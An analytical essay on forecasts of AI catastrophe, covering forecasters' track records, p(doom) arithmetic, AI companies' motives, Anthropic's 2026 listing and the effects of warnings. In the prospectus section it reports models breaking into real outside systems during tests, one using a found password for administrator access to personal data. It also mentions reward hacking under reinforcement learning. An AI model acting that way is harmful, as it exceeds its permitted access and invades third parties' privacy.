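*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month. Events in 2025 followed roughly the predicted order but happened more slowly. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions early in 2026, it found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

The forecasters have revised their dates in both directions, which is a good sign, because failed prophets usually postpone the end rather than bring it closer. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median for AGI from 2028 to around 2030. A new model from the project put the full automation of coding in the early 2030s. Then AI improved faster than they expected in the first months of 2026, and they moved some dates earlier. The next year will be a hard test, because in the scenario AI overtakes the best human programmers in March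 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

Kokotajlo also made earlier forecasts, in a 2021 essay about what the next five years might look like. He correctly foresaw popular chatbots, enormous spending on training and American limits on chip exports, but wrongly expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories. His success is a reason to take his forecasts of AI capabilities seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill people, which requires a different kind of judgement.

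Other people who warn about AI have made worse mistakes. Around 2000, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, to threaten humanity's survival by about 2010. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, but radiologists are still in demand.

Yudkowsky did better at forecasting AI's performance on the Mathematical Olympiad. He and Christiano had publicly compared their odds that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, while the superforecasters later gave 2.3%. All of them thought it unlikely, but an AI did reach the standard, and Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic person in the debate, had given it the highest odds. One result can't establish who is the better forecaster, and he might have been closest simply because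 he tends to expect rapid change.

A warning about a particular model is easier to judge. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. Many news outlets called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI published the full version that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited the episode ever since as proof that AI companies raise false alarms.

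The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, but it is harder to call OpenAI alarmist. The company had said only that misuse was possible, called the delay an experiment and admitted that it might not be the right decision. Later models did make fake text and impersonation much cheaper. The headlines, however, went well beyond the evidence. The case also has little bearing on extinction, which OpenAI had not predicted. Anthropic had better evidence when it held back Mythos in 2026, because the model could already break into computer systems in tests.

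### The record of the sceptics

Most of the sceptics' errors have been predictions that AI would stay weak. In January 2022 LeCun said he thought no text explained that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and he doubted that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would learn it. Chatbots got this right within about a year. In March 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, months before ChatGPT came out.

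Pinker's forecasts between 2019 and 2023 belong on the same list, though few people on either side have admitted an error as frankly as he later did. The admission should make him less confident about the parts of his argument that depend on claims about what AI will never be able to do.

But Marcus was right that language models would keep making things up long after their makers had promised to fix the problem. Sceptics have also been right each year that AI would not end the world within the next year, but they deserve little credit for that because almost everyone warning about AI expected the same.

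Sceptics have generally underestimated how quickly AI would improve, while people warning about its dangers have often overestimated how quickly it would change the world outside the laboratory. These track records don't show how well either side can predict human extinction.

### Why ten quiet years would settle little

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years, and another gives 0.1%. The first therefore gives a 90% chance that this won't happen, and the second gives 99.9%. If it doesn't happen, the result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.11 (99.9 ÷ 90).

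Someone who trusted the two equally at the start should now favour the calmer one by about 53 to 47. If both repeated their forecasts every decade, it would take about 29 quiet decades for the evidence to favour the calmer one by 20 to 1. The tournament's medians are even harder to separate. Alexander points out that humanity reaching 2100 would hardly show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% was the better forecast. Survival would favour the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only 1.03.

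Time is a much better test of extreme forecasts. If the worried forecaster had said 99%, ten quiet years would favour the calmer one by about 100 to 1. Survival to 2036 would therefore count heavily against anyone who said doom by then was nearly certain, but only slightly against Hubinger. A disaster would favour his 10% over the calmer forecaster's 0.1% by 100 to 1.

Events along the way can be better evidence about a forecast than survival is. Even after a heavy discount for overlap, the four AI tests are more informative about the two groups in the tournament than a decade without catastrophe could be. Forecasters who want others to believe their p(doom) should therefore publish predictions about the next year or two that would come out differently if they were wrong. Such predictions are hard to find. In the disagreement study, 22 able people spent eight weeks looking for suitable questions,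 and the best ones closed only a twentieth of the gap.

### What the numbers are good for

A p(doom) is a poor measurement, but it can be a useful summary of what somebody thinks. "A real risk" could mean 1% or 60%, and with a number readers at least know which. They can also see when someone changes their mind, as Alexander did when he lowered his figure from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results.

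Comparisons within one person's answers are probably more reliable than the answers themselves. An expert who is too gloomy about AI is likely to be too gloomy in both the slow and the rapid scenario, so part of the error cancels out when the two are compared. The panel's finding that rapid progress makes catastrophe about five times as likely may therefore be more reliable than the 2% or the 10%. It is also more useful to a government, which can influence how fast AI progresses.

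Some decisions don't require very precise probabilities. In the tournament, superforecasters thought AI much less dangerous than the experts did, yet both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the risks to humanity. One sceptic in the disagreement study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policy.

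That goes too far for expensive policies such as a worldwide halt, which the cost-loss rule might justify at 10% but not at 1%. A government can't learn from these surveys or tournaments which figure is right. But the median in nearly every group was high enough to justify a cheap precaution that is worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%, including the median of 0.12% among people chosen for their scepticism.

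## Do the motives of those who warn matter?

Most people can't check a p(doom), so they look at who is giving it. Many of the best-known people warning about AI work for AI companies or used to, and critics suspect them of profiting from the fear. This suspicion takes several forms, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### What warners stand to gain

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023, after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, that "doomsaying is great marketing." He reasoned that if AI is powerful enough to end the human race, businesses will worry about being left behind without it, and politicians will worry that China might get it first. Talking about a distant catastrophe also costs a company less than dealing with biased software or lost jobs. But Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most of them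 were sincere.

Ball, in Prospect, sees less difference than one might expect between people who promote AI and people who fear it, since both proclaim its "awesome power". He adds that the companies have told this story so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. If so, they may be wrong but aren't cynical. Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, likewise doubts that the industry can be trusted to describe where AI is heading.

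Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, says in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including those that give their models away. Rules can burden smaller competitors more because some of the costs are the same for every developer. A law that cost each developer $100 million would take about 0.1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026, but 10% of the money of a start-up with $1 billion.

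Andreessen's 2023 essay compares campaigns to regulate AI to Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported for the profits. The comparison is useful, but the bootleggers' profits didn't show that alcohol was harmless.

The last charge is that giving warnings can help a person's career. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Ng describes how this could affect even someone who never lies, who might say something mildly worrying, enjoy the attention, say something stronger, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. Companies also gain from a reputation for caution. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because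 of some responsible practice.

### Sceptics have interests too

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, has called the AI companies' fears a "distraction". A slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's sales. In 2025 he publicly rebuked Amodei for wanting to limit chip exports to China, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. But Huang isn't simply defending his customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* also quotes him as saying that if the labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

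Other sceptics have similar interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which do better under light regulation. Ng declares that he strongly favours open-source AI, which he thinks large companies want to regulate out of existence. People can also build careers on scepticism, and Marx hosts a podcast called *Tech Won't Save Us*.

The people running AI companies also have a strong financial reason to sound calm. Before Anthropic's listing, each of its seven founders expected to sell about $250 million of shares and keep more than $17 billion, according to WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?*. They could lose much of that if a government took their warnings seriously enough to stop the work. So a critic has to show that a warning makes someone's money safer, not just that they have money at stake.

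### How much is a speaker's word worth?

A roofer who says a roof leaks will profit from the repair, but the roof may still leak. A speaker's motive can change how much a listener should learn from hearing a claim, but it can't make the claim false.

The **likelihood ratio**, the number by which Bayes' rule multiplies a listener's starting odds, measures this. Here it is the chance that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance if it were not. The table uses invented numbers for a listener who starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19:

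| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio | The listener's 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains something from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7% |
| A researcher who resigns in order to warn | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 34% |
| A company that warns whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5% |

The researcher is unlikely to give a warning whether or not the danger is real. But that warning would be far stronger evidence than the first company's, because people rarely give up a good job over a danger that doesn't exist.

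The last row shows the most that the marketing charge can establish. If a company would have warned whether or not the danger was real, its warning isn't evidence either way, and the listener should go back to 5% but no lower. Critics who expose a warner's motives often write as though they had shown that AI is safe, when at most they have removed one reason for thinking it dangerous. The same calculation applies to reassurance. If a chip maker would call the danger imaginary 95% of the time when it was imaginary and 90% of the time when it was real, its reassurance is almost no evidence of safety.

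A resignation can have a ratio below 10 for two reasons. The first is that many people might have resigned. Suppose 100 researchers decide independently, and each has a 1% chance of leaving with a warning if there is no danger and a 10% chance if there is. The chance that at least one leaves is 63% if there is no danger, and it is almost certain that at least one will if there is. The news that somebody resigned therefore has a ratio of about 1.6, which makes it only slightly better evidence than the company's press release. The number who resign is more informative, since with these invented figures we would expect about ten resignations if the danger is real and one if it is not. The second reason is that colleagues may have persuaded one another, in which case even the number of resignations would overstate the evidence.

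A sincere warning can still be wrong. A resignation is good evidence that someone believes what they say, but it is evidence of danger only if they would have believed something else in a safer world. Some people join AI companies because they are already worried. Coxon went to Anthropic for its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. A person who arrives expecting catastrophe may read ambiguous results as confirmation, and would then resign whether or not the danger was real. So it is useful to ask someone like Coxon what he saw at work that changed his mind.

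### Anthropic's record listing

Kantrowitz wrote that if the warnings of September 2026 were marketing, they were "a massive failure". He thought they would lead politicians to call for hearings and to pause the building of data centres, just when Anthropic and OpenAI needed rapid growth to justify their valuations before selling shares to the public.

Some of the political trouble did arrive. David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, called for a halt to Anthropic's listing until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded more scrutiny of the listing, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). But the listing went ahead on 19 November and was the largest ever. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors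 had wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were available. The company and its founders sold the shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. By the end of the first day Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

The timing doesn't suggest that the warnings lowered the price, though they might still have done so. Mint's *Anthropic IPO valuation* reports that investors were considering a valuation of as much as $2 trillion in early October, a month after Coxon resigned. Their estimates fell after the company gave a briefing on its finances later that month, and again in November when technology shares had their worst day in 19 months.

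So Kantrowitz probably overestimated the damage. That doesn't make the warnings marketing, because people's motives depend on what they expected when they spoke, and in September a good listing was far from certain. Coxon was also leaving the company, and Hubinger was giving a personal opinion.

The listing also does not show that warnings of doom sell shares. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier, which is reason enough to buy. Tegmark accuses the company of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors that it is a "competitive advantage". If he is right, the company used the speed of its progress to sell the shares, and its warnings were an obstacle to selling them.

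Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document that a company gives to investors before it sells shares, contains a different sort of warning. In it, the company says that people inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. *The State of AI* argues that this deserves more weight than years of speeches, because the company can be liable for what it tells investors. However, investors may sue over a risk that a company left out, but are unlikely to sue because it listed one too many. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence said in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation* that worst-case language is typical of such filings and helps with potential liabilities.

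The risk disclosures weren't all routine, though. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the draft Reuters saw had about 80 pages of risks out of 261, while SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, used about 38 out of 277. The most useful parts are the reports of actual incidents, because a lawyer might add a sentence about extinction to be safe but is unlikely to invent a break-in. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, describes Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access and looked at somebody's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks.

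### Were the November proposals costly?

Later that month both companies proposed limits on AI. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing a limit on **perplexity**, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough.

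OpenAI did accept some competitive disadvantage. Pachocki published the company's own figures and admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. The company also says that it suspended work on its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real disadvantage to competitors.

The limits OpenAI proposes have not yet required it to give anything up. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

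A suspicious reader might also wonder about OpenAI's choice of perplexity as the measure, but a limit on it might well restrict the company now. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages. A limit on perplexity would not have restricted that progress. Since then, however, the score has improved a great deal, and OpenAI's next internal model is further ahead still.

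Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released the company's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that this one was not enough. He used OpenAI's figures to show why, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A lower loss means better prediction (loss is the logarithm of perplexity), and a higher index score means a more capable model:

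| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable. Kaplan also thinks such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can train models to earn rewards in unintended ways. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rejecting a rival's measure, but its motives don't need to be settled here, because the numbers support the objection regardless of who makes it.

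On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company also promised that, for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use that model to develop more capable ones. Amodei also wanted a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary by a software developer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic's products still came out on schedule, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement (though index funds had to buy them that day). These are fair reasons not to take the delay on trust. But releasing a model late can be expensive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter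 came from models less than six months old.

The proposed law only partly fits Ng's charge. It would cover developers at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small firms but burden anyone trying to catch up. Amodei says that states should be free to go further and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. In October, *Politico* had reported on a draft bill that Anthropic was privately promoting in Congress. Under that draft, the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, and Anthropic later said it would revise that wording. A company trying to use regulation to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to promote such a weak bill. Wanting light rules for itself is just as self-interested,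 but critics usually attribute that motive to sceptics.

Outside inspection would be a better test of sincerity than another essay. A company that was only advertising would have little reason to let an outsider check whether it had stopped training, especially while its rivals carried on. Both companies have promised evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz says the evaluators have not had all of it, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

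## Do warnings of catastrophe do harm?

People who warn about AI can be sincere and well informed and still do damage. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, erodes their trust, frightens them into giving up, provokes violence and speeds up the race to build the technology. These effects would not make the warnings alarmist, but they might be a good reason to choose different words or keep quiet. Researchers have measured some of these effects and barely studied others.

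### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Those risks include biased software, misinformation and loss of privacy. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who studies such harms, regards warnings of catastrophe as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies.

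Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in full. Talk of extinction is supposed to have four effects:

1. It creates hype about AI and attracts investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves.
3. It helps companies turn public discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

If it does all this, the argument runs, it distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

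The philosophers find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. One of the seven philosophers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but these examples are easy to check. The philosophers do accept some trade-offs, such as the effort spent cleaning bias out of training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

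A few laws can't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, but an experiment can show how such warnings affect individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

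The headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings as follows:

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

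Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction. It was borderline statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Reading about extinction made people more worried about it but did not consistently make them less worried about other harms.

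But participants saw only five headlines on one afternoon, which may not affect people as years of news coverage do. They could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a parliament has a limited number of days and a charity has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly says that the experiments count against a simple theory about individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The distraction argument could still be right about those effects, which nobody has measured well.

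Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that hardly anyone acts on talk of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public. It found that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits the June 2026 poll in which many voters expected extinction but few counted AI among their top issues. But campaigners who fear extinction and talk only about jobs are open to Soares's charge of dishonesty.

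### Crying wolf

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers ignore a real warning because the earlier ones were false. American weather forecasters have reason to worry about this, because about three-quarters of their tornado warnings are false alarms.

Studies disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, compared surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States with local weather records and found that the share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents took shelter. People who *thought* false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because they paid more attention to warnings in general. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 people and found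 that they took less protective action where false alarms were actually more common. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for the strength of the storm and the length of the warning.

Counties differ in many ways besides their false alarms, a problem that a laboratory experiment avoids. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Participants paid a large penalty if they did nothing and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt unnecessarily. Participants made poor decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low,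 and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. People who were also shown the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

So false alarms probably do reduce trust somewhat, though less than the fable suggests, and people forgive them more easily if they know the odds. These findings only partly apply to AI. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within about an hour, and people hear enough of them to learn how reliable they are. A warning about superintelligence may have no date, in which case it never visibly fails. And if the catastrophe can happen only once, nobody can learn from a warning that came true.

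That makes credibility more valuable, because people may need to believe one particular warning. Suppose officials could warn now of a danger that has a 2% chance of being real, and will later have to warn of another that has a 30% chance. Heeding a warning prevents the disaster, and people have a 60% chance of doing so, or 50% after a false alarm. The first warning would then prevent a disaster 1.2% of the time (2% × 60%), but the lost trust would allow the second disaster to happen about 2.9% of the time (98% × 30% × 10%), so the officials should say nothing about the first danger.

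The answer changes if they lose less trust by warning. Suppose they say plainly that the chance is 2%, and a false alarm then lowers the later figure only from 60% to 59%. The loss is then about 0.3%, and the warning is worth giving. People who warn about AI should therefore worry more about overstating their confidence than about being wrong.

### Fear and paralysis

Another objection is that frightened people stop listening or give up. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with messages about smoking, driving and disease. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants to measure how far frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction.

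The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who saw the more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could do what it recommended or that doing it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. Messages also worked better when they asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than for a lasting change of habit. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not increase its effect, although only 21 samples tested this.

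Other reviews are less encouraging. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts these results with a 2013 analysis of just six studies, in which a threat affected only people who felt able to do something about it. Changing what people do is also harder than changing what they think. Only one of the 54 articles covered by *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* measured behaviour, and in that one a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

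Warnings about AI can't offer people an equivalent of the vaccination. A smoker who learns that smoking causes cancer can quit, but people who learn that superintelligence might kill everyone have no comparable way to protect themselves. Most of the studies were about dangers people can reduce for themselves, so even the better results may be too optimistic here. They do suggest that a warning with a practical request, such as writing to a representative about a particular bill, will achieve more than a vivid account of how everyone dies. They don't support the idea that the public can't bear to hear about the danger.

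### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. According to court papers quoted in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, an Associated Press report (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". It allegedly included threats against Altman and a remark that anyone who advocated killing should lead by example.

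He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he faces federal and local charges and that his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August.

The attack started an argument about who else was to blame. Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*. He was referring to a hostile article about himself, not to predictions of extinction, and in the same post he called fear of AI justified. The Future of Life Institute condemned the violence, as did PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat forum about two years before the attack and posted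 34 messages there. One of them, quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," and a moderator warned him for it. PauseAI argued that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to address them.

If the prosecutors are right, fear of extinction helped determine his target. That doesn't make everyone who expressed the fear responsible for what he did. A scientist who truthfully reports that a factory is poisoning a river is not to blame if a reader attacks the owner, but would be partly to blame if the report hinted that somebody should. One case, involving a man who may have been psychotic, can't show whether the warnings make violence more common.

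People who say that everyone will die have a particular duty to argue against violence, because a desperate reader might conclude that anything is justified to prevent that outcome. That conclusion is wrong even if the danger is as great as they say. Killing an executive would not stop the research at one company, let alone at its rivals, and it would discredit the people asking for a halt. Those who warn of the danger lose nothing by saying this whenever they describe it.

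### Did the warnings start the race?

The history of the AI companies largely supports Pinker's remark that many of the people racing to build AI had warned about it. In May 2015 Altman, who had publicly called machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence, wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop it anyway, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. Five years later several of its senior staff left to found Anthropic, partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety. In 2026 Coxon described the same reasoning among his colleagues there.

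Each of these decisions may have been sensible, but together they created three rivals instead of one, and each new rival gave the others a reason to hurry.

The warnings probably made the AI race start sooner, though nobody can say by how much. ChatGPT may explain the investment, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, but that doesn't rule out a role for the warnings, because OpenAI made ChatGPT and was founded partly out of fear of Google's AI. The race might have happened anyway, since useful AI is worth a lot of money to companies that have never worried about extinction.

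In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the **self-fulfilling prophecy**, a false belief that makes people behave in a way that makes it come true. His example was a solvent bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. In the AI race, the self-fulfilling prophecy is that somebody else will build the technology regardless, not that it will kill everyone. Once enough companies believe that somebody else will build it, that becomes true. Someone who warns of the danger and adds that the race is unstoppable therefore does more harm than someone who gives only the warning.

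### Prophecies that defeat themselves

Merton had written in 1936 about the opposite case, a prediction that helps to prevent what it foretells. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would collect in fewer and fewer hands while workers grew poorer. His preaching helped workers to organise, and their unions slowed the process he had predicted. The warning about the ozone layer also helped to prevent what it foretold.

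It may seem that nobody could make an accurate forecast if people respond to it, but they can. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody does anything, and that every percentage point in a public forecast prompts enough precautions to cut the risk by half a point:

| Public forecast | Risk after people respond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 0% |

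A forecaster who announces 13.3% will be exactly right. One who prefers the larger figure can say "20% if nobody acts", which is also true. But a forecaster who doubles the true figure gets the best result, which creates a temptation to exaggerate.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has built a theory close to that temptation. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) he proposes "enlightened doomsaying". His reasoning goes roughly like this:

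1. People often know that a catastrophe is possible without really believing it, so they don't act on what they know.
2. They would act if the catastrophe seemed as real to them as something that had already happened.
3. They should therefore think of it as fixed in the future, and work out from there what to do now so that it won't occur.

This is contradictory, because a disaster that people avert was never inevitable. Dupuy accepts the paradox and leaves a little uncertainty about whether the disaster will come. He likes to retell a story by the philosopher Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of being ignored, dresses in mourning for people who will drown the next day. Noah tells the crowd that he has come so that his prophecy will prove false. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build the ark.

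Whether this is honest depends on what the listeners know. People who agree to imagine a disaster as certain, to help them prepare for it, are deceiving nobody, any more than they do in a fire drill. But somebody who privately puts the risk at 10% and tells the public that doom is certain is lying, and the warning is alarmist even if it saves the world. (Yudkowsky and Soares aren't using Dupuy's method, because they say they mean their prediction literally.)

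The lie probably wouldn't work very well either. The invented forecaster who announced 40% succeeded only because people took more precautions with every extra percentage point. In the research on fear, frightening people beyond a moderate level had no further effect, and in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment people followed advice more often when they knew the odds. Exaggeration also risks losing the trust that a later warning may need.

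### The cost of silence

The harm that warnings can do has to be weighed against the harm of failing to act on a real danger. In November 1985 the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted and melted part of its ice cap. The mudflows buried the town of Armero and killed about 23,000 people in all. A month earlier, scientists had published a map showing that the town was in danger. Barry Voight, a volcanologist who studied the disaster, concluded in 1990 that the authorities had been unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

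The officials at Armero considered the harm of moving people unnecessarily but gave too little weight to the harm of leaving them there. Armero is a single case, memorable because it ended so badly, but the same mistake is possible elsewhere, including with AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, criticises the *Nature* editorial for dismissing "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk as unconstructive. Whether such talk is constructive depends partly on whether the danger is real, so nobody can settle the question by looking only at the effects of the talk.

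Staying silent also misleads people. If researchers inside AI companies kept their fears private to avoid upsetting anyone, outsiders would reasonably take their apparent calm as evidence of safety, and politicians would make decisions with less information than the companies had.

### Reword it or withhold it?

Bad effects are usually a reason to reword a warning. Someone worried about losing the public's trust can give the odds and say what would change them, and someone worried about causing despair can suggest something useful to do. Neither change makes the warning weaker or less true. A fair statement of the odds may still upset people, but it is worth making when the danger is serious and they can do something about it.

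There is a case for withholding a warning when the information in it is dangerous and no wording would make it safe. A biologist who realises how to make a virus deadlier shouldn't publish the method to prove that the risk is real. Even then, withholding the details is usually enough. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker first, and publish once the maker has had time to fix it. A warning might also be best kept private if nobody could act on it and it would cause a panic. But people can act on warnings about AI, because its development depends on decisions that companies and governments make every month.

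The charge that warnings encourage a race to build AI is the hardest to answer by choosing better words. However carefully it is phrased, a warning that AI could be powerful enough to end civilisation will attract some people to the technology. In 2014, when few investors took superintelligence seriously, there was a reasonable argument for discussing it quietly with scientists and governments and not with ambitious entrepreneurs. That argument has little force now that the entrepreneurs are already racing. If the warnings stopped today, the companies would still have the same commercial reasons to continue, and would face less public pressure to slow down.
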